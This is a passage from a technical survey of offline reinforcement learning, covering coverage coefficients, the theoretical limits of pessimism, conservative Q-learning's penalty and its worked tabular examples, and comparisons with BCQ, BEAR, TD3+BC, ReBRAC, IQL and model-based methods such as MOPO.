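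These guarantees assume that rewards are recorded correctly and that the penalty for uncertainty is at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action, including those absent from the data. In tabular problems, such a penalty can be computed from the number of times each action was taken in each state. Neural networks have no comparable formula, so practical methods use substitutes such as disagreement within an ensemble. Conservative Q-learning instead lowers its value estimates by changing the training loss, and its lower-bound theorems hold under their own conditions.

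Jin and colleagues allow the data collector to choose actions in any way, even adversarially, but each recorded reward and next state must follow the real environment's probabilities, given the recorded state and action. Hospital files break this condition if doctors chose treatments based on symptoms they did not write down. A penalty does not correct for such errors. If someone scored every trial of action A 0.3 too high, its lower bound would be 0.5 but its true value would be about 0.3. With 10,000 trials scored the same way, the lower bound would rise to 0.59.

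### Coverage of one policy or of all policies

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with a *concentrability coefficient*. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its (discounted) time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data with that state and action. The coefficient $C^\pi$ is the smallest number for which

$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^\pi \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

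A coefficient of 1 means that the data match the policy's own behavior. A coefficient of 10 means that the policy visits some state-action pair ten times as often as it appears in the data. If the policy visits a pair that the data lack, the coefficient is infinite.

Guarantees for standard methods usually required a limit on this coefficient for every policy, including bad ones, much like the factor $C(\Pi)$ in Kumar and colleagues' bound. In the dataset with 91 actions, the coefficient is 1.1 for the policy that always takes the best action but 1,000 for a policy that always takes one of the others. To satisfy such a condition, a hospital would need many records of every bad treatment in every kind of patient. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the requirement as often too restrictive in practice, particularly in high-dimensional problems.

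Pessimism needs the data to cover only one good policy. For a single decision with $N$ records, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that its average shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\ln(2N|\mathcal{A}|)}{N}}$$

where $C^*$ is the coefficient of the best policy. The same kind of bound holds relative to any other policy, with that policy's coefficient in place of $C^*$. If the data miss the best policy but cover the second best, pessimism does nearly as well as the second best, and the learner does not need to know in advance which policies the data cover. This is pessimism's main advantage, because a practitioner can rarely check whether the records contain the best policy but often knows that they contain a decent one.

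The amount of data needed can still be large. For tasks with $H$ steps and $S$ states, *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the best possible method needs about $H^3SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ recorded episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best total reward. With 10 steps, 100 states, $C^* = 2$, and $\varepsilon = 1$ when the maximum total reward is 10, this comes to 200,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Earlier methods either needed more data or reached this rate only after a large initial amount (the burn-in cost). *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) removed the burn-in cost with a simpler method that estimates the transition probabilities and then plans with them.

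Steier (2025), in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the coefficient is infinite. He recommends estimating coverage before trying to improve a policy. When coverage is poor, he advises reporting a range for the policy's value and delaying deployment until more data can be collected.

If most of the data come from an expert, copying can be better than pessimism. Suppose the same decision is made repeatedly, and the data are known to contain the best action more than half the time. The probability that the most common action is not the best one then shrinks exponentially with the number of records. If each record has a two-thirds chance of containing the best action, 100 records limit the average loss from copying to at most 0.3% of the reward range. Pessimism's guarantee improves only with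 the square root of the number of records, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of its penalty is optimal both for such data and for data with poorer coverage. This conflict disappears in one-step problems with two or more contexts (for example, two kinds of patient), where pessimism matches the best possible rate for every level of coverage, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing that level.

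### The dispute over optimality

Xiao and colleagues question whether worst-case theory favors pessimism at all. They study a single choice among $k$ actions, with a fixed number of trials $n_i$ for each action $i$, and score each action by its average plus $\alpha/\sqrt{n_i}$. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy and a positive value makes it optimistic. For every $\alpha$ in a range symmetric around zero, the worst-case regret is at most

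$$12\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of trials of the least-tested action. No rule can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. The least-tested action may be the best one, which hurts pessimism, or a bad one with lucky trials, which hurts the other two rules.

This result is compatible with the greedy rule's failure with 91 actions because the two analyses allow different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the data cover the best action to a stated degree. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of trials and allow any action to be the best, including one with a single trial. In their setting, pessimism can lose as much as the greedy rule.

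The rules still behave differently on particular problems. In simulations with 100 actions, pessimism did best when the data contained many trials of the best or tenth-best action and few of the rest. Optimism did best when the data contained few trials of the good actions and many of the bad ones, which made the bad ones easy to rule out. With two actions, each rule did better on half the problems. As the number of actions grew, the share of problems on which pessimism did better approached 100%. Xiao and colleagues explain that optimism needs good evidence about all the bad actions, whereas pessimism needs it about only one good action.

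They also prove that for any rule, there is a problem where its regret is many times that of a rule better suited to the problem, and this multiple grows without limit as the data grow. They therefore propose dividing a rule's regret by how hard it is to estimate the best action's value when that action is known. Pessimism keeps this ratio below a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of trials. For greedy and optimistic rules, the ratio can grow arbitrarily faster. In this sense pessimism is preferable, because it does well whenever the data are good enough to evaluate the best action.

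*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that if true rewards come from a known prior distribution, no policy has a higher return, averaged over problems, than one that picks the action with the highest expected reward given the data. A pessimistic policy can at best match it. This greedy policy differs from the greedy rule that fails with 91 actions because it uses Bayesian estimates, which already pull averages based on little data toward the prior.

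The case for pessimism therefore depends on how far the decision-maker trusts a prior. In the two-action example, changing the assumed mean from 0.3 to 0.5 changed which action was better. A company that has tested hundreds of similar actions can estimate that mean and should probably use it, but someone searching a large space far from the data usually cannot estimate it.

### When coverage is not enough

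Large problems also require a *function class*, the set of Q-functions the learner can represent, such as those a given network can compute. Supervised learning often needs only *realizability*, which means that the class contains the true function. In 2019, Chen and Jiang conjectured that offline learning needs more than realizability, even with data that cover every policy. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*.

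Their hard problems look easy because they have only two actions, the coverage coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, and the function class has two members, which include the true Q-function of every policy. Yet any algorithm with fewer than about $S^{1/3}$ records, where $S$ is the number of states, can fall short of the best policy by a constant fraction of the maximum possible return. If the states were 10-by-10 black-and-white images, that would be about ten billion records, ignoring the constant.

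The difficulty comes from states in the data that no policy can reach. These states make coverage look high, but they create misleading correlations between reachable and unreachable states, and the learner needs far more data to tell the two apart. Foster and colleagues call this *over-coverage*. They also prove a version of the result for data generated by real policies, where the required number of records grows either as a power of the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon.

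These theorems are consistent with the guarantee for pessimistic value iteration because that guarantee makes a stronger assumption. In the linear problems of Jin and colleagues, the exact Bellman update of any value function is also linear in the features, so the learner can always represent its own targets. The general form of this condition, *Bellman completeness*, is hard to ensure because enlarging a function class can break it. The class must also contain the Bellman update of every function added. Using a larger network therefore does not ensure that the theory applies better. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) notes that earlier work had relaxed either the coverage assumption or the function-class assumption, but never both.

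A weaker coverage condition for linear problems requires only that the data vary in every feature direction. Foster and colleagues cite a result by Amortila and colleagues (2020) that, under this condition, some problems with only two states remain unsolvable even with infinite data.

### Learning from one result per trajectory

The guarantees so far assume a recorded reward at every step, but many datasets contain only a final result, such as whether a patient recovered or which of two attempts a person preferred. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how much more data is needed to learn from final results alone.

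In their basic setting, each trajectory has one label that equals its total reward on average. Their algorithm fits a value function and a model of the hidden reward at each step, so that the modeled rewards add up to the labels. Among the pairs that fit well, it favors those that give the current policy a low value relative to the recorded actions, then improves the policy against that estimate. Assuming realizability and completeness, it needs about $H^4C^*/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, and Ren and Xie prove that the dependence on $H$ and $\varepsilon$ is unavoidable. With a reward at every step, the corresponding lower bound grows with $H^3$, so learning from a single label requires about $H$ times as many trajectories, or a hundred times as many for a task with 100 steps.

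Preferences between pairs of trajectories give a guarantee with the same leading dependence on $H$ and coverage. This setting is a simplified version of how developers train reward models for language models. It assumes that people choose according to a fixed formula, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory rises with how much its total reward exceeds the other's. The guarantee's additional constants depend on that formula.

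Good coverage of each step may not be enough when the objective itself is a single final result. Suppose a task has 30 steps with a right and a wrong action at each, and it succeeds only if every action is right. The data can contain the right action half the time at each step, which gives a coverage coefficient of 2, but trajectories with all 30 right are extremely rare, and a failure label does not identify which step went wrong. Ren and Xie prove that for tasks with $H$ steps, any learner needs at least $2^{H-2}$ trajectories to guarantee an average shortfall below 1/8, which is about 268 million for 30 steps. They also show that the requirement grows only polynomially with $H$ for objectives where the final result preserves enough information about each step's reward and the learner knows in advance how the steps combine.

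## Penalizing unsupported actions in offline reinforcement learning

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) builds pessimism into the training loss instead of subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. It lowers the values of actions that the learned policy favors and raises the values of actions in the dataset. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, which needs no model of the behavior policy. They added it to standard algorithms with about 20 lines of code.

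### The loss and its solution

CQL adds two terms, with a weight $\alpha$, to the usual squared error between $Q(s,a)$ and its Bellman target $y$:

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]}_{\text{push down}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]}_{\text{push up}}\Big) + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

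Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\mu$ is a distribution over actions that follows the learned policy. If the policy chooses each action as often as it appears in the data, the two terms cancel. Both terms apply only at states in the dataset, because the Bellman update uses values only at those states. The trained policy can still reach states unlike those in the dataset when deployed, and the penalty does not directly address this.

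A table of values shows what the loss does. Take one state, and let $p(a)$ be the share of its records that contain action $a$. Let $B(a)$ be the action's *backup*, which is its average Bellman target. Each entry in a table can move independently, so the minimum is where the derivative with respect to each $Q(a)$ is zero:

$$\alpha\,(\mu(a)-p(a)) + p(a)\,(Q(a)-B(a)) = 0$$

Dividing by $p(a)$ gives

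$$Q(a) = B(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{p(a)}-1\right)$$

An action loses $9\alpha$ if the policy picks it ten times as often as it appears in the data, and gains $\alpha$ if the policy never picks it.

Suppose a state has three recorded actions, and the policy has settled on action 3 because its backup is the highest. The true value of action 3 is 0.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
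| Share of the data | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Backup | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Value at $\alpha=0.05$ | 1.05 | 0.85 | 2.05 |
| Value at $\alpha=0.1$ | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Value at $\alpha=0.2$ | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

Action 3 loses $19\alpha$, since $1/0.05 - 1 = 19$, and the other two gain $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the false value of action 3 is still the highest. Actions 1 and 3 tie at $\alpha = 0.1$, and any larger weight makes the policy switch to action 1.

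The data contain action 3, so an error this large would probably come from the next state's value, where the policy may have picked an action that isn't in the data. But the formula doesn't account for whether the backup is right. If action 3 were truly worth 3, a weight of 0.2 would still reject it, and the policy would lose 2 each time it reached this state.

The penalty also doesn't depend on the number of records. Action 3 has five trials if the state has 100 records and 50,000 if it has a million, but the penalty is $19\alpha$ in both cases. In pessimistic value iteration, by contrast, the penalties shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the count. Kumar and colleagues sketch a variant that divides by the count instead of the share, so its penalty shrinks as records accumulate. They also show that the weight $\alpha$ needed for their guarantees falls as the data grow, so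 keeping $\alpha$ fixed while collecting more data makes the method more conservative than necessary.

The division by $p(a)$ is undefined for an action with no records. The squared error doesn't constrain that action's value, so the push-down term lowers it without limit. In a neural network, the weights shared with recorded actions partly counteract this decrease.

### From the loss to an algorithm

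The choice of $\mu$ needs care. In the example, a weight of 0.2 made action 1 the best. If $\mu$ then moved entirely to action 1 while the backups stayed the same, the next solution would be 0.8, 1.0 and 3.2. Action 3 would again have the highest value, and the policy could alternate between the two actions forever.

Kumar and colleagues define $\mu$ inside the loss as the distribution that maximizes the expected value plus an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over several actions. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a))$, and the push-down term becomes a *log-sum-exp*:

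$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. For action values of 1.0, 0.8 and 3.0, it equals 3.22, and 80% of the downward pressure falls on action 3. As that action's value falls, more of the pressure shifts to the other actions, so the oscillation disappears.

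The spreading also weakens the penalty. With a weight of 0.2 and fixed backups, the values settle at 1.08, 0.89 and 1.44, so action 3 still has the highest value. This changes only when the weight exceeds about 0.31, and at 0.5 the values are 1.11, 0.93 and 0.75. A weight that is large enough when the policy always picks one action can therefore be too small for the form people use in practice.

The full algorithm repeats two steps, a million times on most of the robot tasks:

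1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions, compute their Bellman targets, and adjust the Q-function to reduce the loss.
2. If the method uses a separate policy network, adjust it toward actions with higher values, with an entropy bonus that discourages it from committing too early.

The policy learns at about a tenth of the Q-function's rate, because one of the method's theorems assumes that the policy changes slowly.

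When there are only a few possible actions, the sum can be calculated exactly. For continuous actions, Kumar and colleagues estimated it from ten random actions and ten actions from the current policy, reweighted to correct for how they were drawn. This estimate was noisy for a simulated hand with 24 joints. A variant that replaces the uniform starting distribution with the previous policy trained more steadily on the hand but did much worse on the harder mazes.

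### Setting the weight automatically

Rather than fix $\alpha$, the user can set a budget $\tau$ for the gap between the log-sum-exp and the average value of recorded actions:

$$\min_Q\max_{\alpha\ge 0}\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big]-\tau\Big)+\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

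When the gap exceeds the budget, $\alpha$ rises and strengthens the penalty, and when the gap is below the budget, $\alpha$ falls toward zero. On a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, automatic tuning of $\alpha$ averaged a return of 0.53 out of 1, compared with 0.21 for a fixed weight of 5. On a larger maze, the returns were 0.15 and 0.02.

Using a budget means choosing the budget instead of $\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues tried three values. With a budget of 2, $\alpha$ sometimes rose into the millions and the Q-values fell to about minus a million. A budget of 10 worked for simulated walking robots, but the Q-values climbed above a million on several datasets of human demonstrations, so they used 5 for those. They chose by inspecting predicted values on the data, which required no new trials but could miss smaller failures.

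In the three-action example, the gap between the log-sum-exp and the average recorded value is 3.22 − 1.01 = 2.21. With a budget of 5 or 10, the weight would fall to zero and the false value of 3 would go uncorrected. The budget is measured in the same units as the rewards, so a budget that suits one task is a poor guide for another.

### What the theorems cover

Kumar and colleagues first analyze the loss without the push-up term. Its solution is $B(a)-\alpha\mu(a)/p(a)$. If the weight $\alpha$ is large enough, the estimate for every action at recorded states is at or below its true value. But the penalty also lowers the estimated value of a policy that copies the data exactly, by $\alpha$ at every step, which adds up to $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. With a weight of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate for this fully supported policy is 20 below its true value. Levine and colleagues call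 this version too conservative.

In a table, the push-up term adds $\alpha$ back to every action in the state. It leaves their order alone, but it passes higher values back to earlier states. The cost is that single actions can now look too good, as action 1 does at 1.2 if its backup of 1.0 is correct. The guarantee therefore covers only the expected value under the policy. When $\mu$ equals the policy $\pi$,

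$$\hat V^\pi(s) \le V^\pi(s) - \alpha\Big[(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}D\Big](s) + \text{sampling error}, \qquad D(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{p(a|s)}-1\right)$$

The matrix inverse sums the penalty over the states the policy goes on to visit, discounting later ones. If the Bellman targets are exact, the sampling error is zero and any positive $\alpha$ gives a lower bound. Otherwise, $\alpha$ must be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the sampling error. The required $\alpha$ is inversely proportional to $D(s)$, so it becomes very large when the policy hardly differs from the data, and no $\alpha$ is large enough when the policy matches the data exactly.

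Ranking the actions correctly can require a smaller penalty weight than satisfying the bound. In the example, a weight of 0.12 gives action 3 a value of 0.72 and action 1 a value of 1.12. The policy correctly rejects action 3, although the estimate for that action is still 0.72 too high. Lowering that estimate to the true value of 0 would require a weight of 3/19, or about 0.16.

The theorems assume that every action whose value the penalty lowers has *support*, meaning a nonzero share of the records in that state. The proof for a policy that changes during training also requires each change to be small. Kumar and colleagues show that the term that raises values must use the data's distribution, because with any other distribution the bound may not hold for some policy's value.

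They extend the results to Q-functions that are linear in known features, and to neural networks that are trained in single small steps and behave almost linearly. They leave the case of ordinary deep networks open. When states are camera images or joint angles, each state usually appears in the data only once, with one action. Every other action in that state has an empirical probability of zero, so the support assumption fails if read literally. The theorems explain why the loss should lower inflated values, but they don't provide a guarantee for the values a trained network outputs.

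### Why penalizing values also restrains the policy

The average penalty $D(s)$ can be rewritten as

$$D(s) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a|s)-p(a|s))^2}{p(a|s)}$$

This is zero when the policy matches the data and positive otherwise. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, identify it as the Pearson chi-square divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Kumar and colleagues prove that maximizing the policy's value under the conservative Q-function, once training has converged, is equivalent to maximizing

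$$J(\pi,\hat M) - \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\left[D(s)\right]$$

where $J(\pi,\hat M)$ is the return the policy would earn if the world behaved exactly as the records suggest. A user who never writes down a constraint on the policy imposes one anyway.

The constraint penalizes rare actions heavily. The table gives the penalty for a policy that always takes one action, along with that policy's KL divergence from the data.

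| Action's share of the data | Chi-square | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 19 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 6.9 |

An action that is ten times rarer costs about ten times more under the chi-square penalty, whereas the KL divergence grows by only 2.3.

Kumar and colleagues also use this form to compare the final policy with the behaviour policy. With high probability, the final policy's true return is at least the behaviour policy's, plus its improvement over the behaviour policy in the environment estimated from the data, minus an allowance for sampling error. The improvement is at least $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ times the average divergence between the two policies. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of records per state, but part of it grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99. For long tasks, the guarantee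 is probably too loose to justify deploying a policy.

### The 2020 experiments

To check CQL's lower bound, Kumar and colleagues trained policies offline for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, and subtracted each policy's actual discounted return from the value its Q-function predicted. They compared CQL with the common practice of taking the lowest prediction among several critics and with BEAR, a method from Kumar's 2019 work on bootstrapping error. BEAR limits the policy instead of the values.

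| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the push-up term | BEAR | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43.2 | −151.4 | 65.9 | 3.71 million | 24,050 |
| Mixed | −10.9 | −22.9 | 1,399 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Medium | −7.5 | −156.7 | 4.3 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

Only the two versions of CQL underestimated the true value on all three datasets, and the push-up term removed between 50% and 95% of that underestimate. Using twenty critics helped but still left a large overestimate, although later work used large critic ensembles much more effectively. These results come from three datasets for one simulated robot, so they support the theory but don't show that the bound holds generally.

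The performance tests mostly used D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets for simulated robots, where a random policy scores roughly 0 and an expert roughly 100. The earlier methods in the comparison, BEAR and two versions of BRAC, all penalize or restrict departure from the behaviour policy.

| Dataset | Copying the data | Best of BEAR and BRAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 109.0 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
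| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.1 | 45.5 | 44.4 |
| Walker, random-expert | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Ant maze, medium | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Ant maze, large | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robot hand, pen (cloned data) | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |
| Robot hand, moving a ball (human data) | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

CQL's gains were largest where the data mixed good and bad behavior, or where the policy had to join parts of several unsuccessful trips through a maze. On most datasets from a single policy, CQL roughly matched the earlier methods. It did worse than copying on the pen dataset, and no method learned to move the ball. Copying also did as well as CQL on the medium-expert Hopper data, where CQL's value estimates looked much better than its rivals'.

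The published margins deserve some caution. The paper reports identical baseline scores, to the decimal, for two different Walker datasets, so at least one row is probably a copying error. On Atari games with only 1% of a standard dataset, CQL scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, where the best alternative scored 384. With 10% of the data, one alternative beat CQL on Seaquest and another beat it on Asterix.

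Zhang and colleagues mixed random and expert behavior to build datasets of a million transitions for the Walker and HalfCheetah robots, with the random share ranging from 50% to 90%. CQL's score fell as the random share rose. CQL's tabular solution suggests one reason. Where both sources act in the same state, the penalty for choosing an expert action is $\alpha$ each time if that action makes up half the records, and $9\alpha$ if it makes up a tenth. Zhang and colleagues stress another reason, that uniform sampling from such data rarely selects the expert transitions.

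### When the penalty is too strong

CQL penalizes a policy for favoring an action more strongly than the policy that collected the data did, even where the data are plentiful. If doctors used ten treatments equally often and thousands of records showed one to be best, CQL would subtract $9\alpha$ from the estimated value of always choosing it.

*Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yeom, Jo and colleagues, 2024) measured this side effect on a pendulum task, where the action is a torque between −2 and 2. In one case, the recorded torques were spread evenly over the whole range, and the policy chose torques close to 0. The data covered those torques well, so there was little to correct. CQL still gave them values that were much too low and other torques values that were too high, and both errors grew with $\alpha$. The policy's density at 0 was about eight times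 the data's, so the formula gives a penalty of about $7\alpha$ there.

Removing the penalty would fix this case, but the policy needed the penalty when the recorded torques clustered around −1 and 1 and it chose torques near 0, where there was almost no data. A single penalty weight for all states can't suit both situations, and the policy moves between them during training.

Yeom and colleagues' remedy multiplies CQL's penalty by a factor that depends on how common the policy's actions are in the data. The factor is 1 if an action's estimated probability $\hat p(a|s)$ is below a threshold $c$, and $c/\hat p(a|s)$ otherwise. With a threshold of 0.1 in the three-action example, the penalty would be a fifth of its usual size for a policy that chose action 1 and unchanged for one that chose action 3. The threshold should fall as the dataset grows, because a smaller share of the data then contains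 enough records.

They prove that the expected value under the policy remains a lower bound when $\alpha$ is large enough, and that the average penalty is smaller than CQL's. On the pendulum, their method removed most of the unnecessary bias and kept the penalty where it was needed. They also report higher scores than earlier methods on many D4RL tasks. However, the method requires an estimate of the behaviour policy, which CQL was designed to avoid, and a poor estimate would relax the penalty in the wrong states.

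In 2021, Zhang and colleagues instead strengthened the push-up term in each state by the chi-square divergence, up to a limit $\Delta$. The average penalty on a policy is then zero if its divergence is below the limit, and otherwise depends only on the excess. In the tabular case, this raises the value of every action in a state equally, so it wouldn't change which action has the highest value there. But it raises the estimated value of reaching that state, which can make a route through it worth taking again.

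Excessive pessimism is hard to detect from fixed data. If a good action's estimated value is too low, the policy will not choose it, and the data do not show the reward it would have produced.

### Limiting the policy instead

Another family of methods restricts which actions can be used in a Bellman target or taken by the final policy, without changing the value estimates. *Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ), from Fujimoto and colleagues' 2018 paper, trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions. In each state the model proposes several candidates, a small network adjusts each one within a narrow range, and the critic picks the one with the highest estimated value. The chosen action can't be much better than the best one the generative model proposes, so BCQ misses rare good actions if the model fails to propose them.

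BEAR relaxes this restriction. It keeps the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between samples from the learned policy and samples from the data, below a threshold. When estimated from few samples, this distance is small for a policy that concentrates on one part of the range of recorded actions, so the policy may specialize as long as it stays where there are data. This follows the finding in Kumar's 2019 work that an action's presence in the data matters more than its frequency.

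Restricting the policy does not correct the Q-function's false values for unsupported actions. Kumar and colleagues tested this in 2020 by comparing a Q-function's highest value among random actions with its value for the recorded action. On expert Hopper data, the Q-function of BEAR, which restricts the policy, rated the best random action above the recorded one throughout training. The gap kept growing, and the policy's performance eventually collapsed. CQL's Q-function generally rated the recorded actions higher, and CQL's performance did not collapse after the same amount of training. Limits on the policy can block unsupported actions, but the remaining false values still pull the policy toward them and can spread to recorded actions through the network's shared weights.

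*TD3+BC*, published in 2021, is much simpler. It takes a standard actor-critic algorithm called TD3 and changes the policy's objective to

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\Big]$$

The second part is ordinary copying, or *behavioral cloning*. The algorithm divides $\lambda$ by the average size of the Q-values, so the balance between the two parts doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, and a single setting can work for many tasks.

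The squared distance pulls the policy toward the average recorded action, which is a bad choice when some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. Only the value term can pull the policy to one side, and the critic has no data in the middle from which to learn that those actions are bad.

*ReBRAC* (2023) keeps this objective and also subtracts the same squared distance from the Bellman target, so a next action far from the recorded one lowers the value passed back. The two penalties have separate weights, which makes the method more flexible but adds a setting to tune. ReBRAC also uses deeper networks, larger batches and layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network and tends to limit extreme extrapolation.

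In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) add a correction to TD3+BC and to Diffusion-QL, which has a more expressive policy. Before using the policy's action, they shift it a short distance in the direction that raises a pessimistic value, the average of two critics minus half the difference between them. They report better scores for both methods. Because the shift is small and starts from the policy's own action, it can correct a slightly unreliable choice but not a policy that has already moved far from the data.

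### Learning only from recorded actions

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), published in 2021, never asks the critic about an unrecorded action during training. It needs some stand-in for the maximum in the Bellman target, and it obtains one by fitting a state value $V(s)$ to the Q-values of recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

$$\min_V\;\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[w\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big], \qquad w=\begin{cases}\kappa & \text{if } Q(s,a)\ge V(s)\\ 1-\kappa & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

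At $\kappa=0.5$ this gives the ordinary average, and as $\kappa$ approaches 1 it approaches the highest value among the recorded actions. IQL then fits $Q(s,a)$ to $r+\gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the recorded next state. Last, it trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each in proportion to $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$ so better actions count more.

In the three-action state, the average value is 1.01. IQL's state value is 1.58 with $\kappa=0.9$ and 2.66 with $\kappa=0.99$. With $\kappa=0.9$, weighted copying raises the probability of action 3 from 5% to 30% when $\beta=1$ and to 96% when $\beta=3$. IQL would therefore take a rare action that is truly worth 3, whereas CQL with a weight of 0.2 and a committed policy would reject it. However, IQL would also take the action if the estimate of 3 were wrong.

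IQL is less likely to produce such a false value because its targets contain no values of unrecorded actions. But if an action led to a good outcome by chance the one time someone tried it, IQL with a high $\kappa$ treats that outcome as achievable. In an environment with random outcomes, raising $\kappa$ can therefore make the method overestimate the chance of a good outcome.

| Method | What holds it to the data | Training uses values of unrecorded actions? |
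|---|---|---|
| CQL | A penalty on the values themselves | Yes, mainly to push them down |
| BCQ | A generative model that proposes the actions | Only close to recorded ones |
| BEAR | A limit on the distance between samples | Only where the limit allows them |
| TD3+BC | Squared distance in the policy's objective | Yes, for the policy's own actions |
| ReBRAC | Squared distance in the objective and the targets | Yes, with a deduction |
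| IQL | Fitting only to recorded actions, then weighted copying | No |

### Choosing among them

If the records come from one competent policy, copying it is the first thing to try, and a simple constraint such as TD3+BC's is a natural next step. In the 2020 scores on expert data, CQL did about as well as copying for HalfCheetah and Hopper, and clearly better only for Walker. When the data come from many sources, a tight constraint holds the policy close to the bad behavior as well as the good, while CQL and IQL can favor the better part of the mixture. CQL's penalty rises steeply as actions become rarer, so IQL is the more natural choice when good actions are rare and outcomes are not very random.

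Methods that avoid CQL's sampled log-sum-exp, such as TD3+BC and IQL, are better suited to continuous actions with many dimensions, and these two also take less compute. BCQ and BEAR need an estimate of the behaviour policy, which is hard to obtain when the data come from several sources, and they are now mostly of historical interest.

CQL is the better starting point for deciding whether to deploy a policy, because that decision needs a value estimate that is unlikely to be too high. On all three Hopper datasets, BEAR's estimates exceeded the true returns, once by 1,399, whereas CQL's estimates were too low. A CQL estimate above the current policy's known return is useful evidence for a trial, but it should not be the only evidence, because CQL's guarantee against overestimation is proved for tables and not for deep networks. An estimate below the current return is hard to interpret, since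 the policy may be bad or the penalty too strong.

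## Measuring uncertainty and rejecting uncertain plans

CQL's penalty depends on how strongly the policy favors an action compared with the data, whether or not the value estimate is wrong. Other methods first estimate how wrong a prediction is likely to be, then lower its value or reject any plan that relies on it.

Many of these methods learn a model of the environment, which predicts the next state for any state and action. The planner then tests policies in the model as if it were a simulator, and each simulated sequence of steps is called a *rollout*. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) take this approach because the model learns from every recorded transition, even when rewards are rare, and because ordinary supervised learning is more stable than bootstrapping. A model can also make predictions for states missing from the data, where CQL's penalty never applies. In their experiments,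 MBPO, a standard model-based algorithm with no offline protection, easily beat soft actor-critic on two offline tasks.

But the planner can now exploit errors in the model. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can drive through a shelf, the planner will find that route.

### A graded penalty and a hard stop

MOPO subtracts a multiple of the model's estimated error $u(s,a)$ from every simulated reward:

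$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

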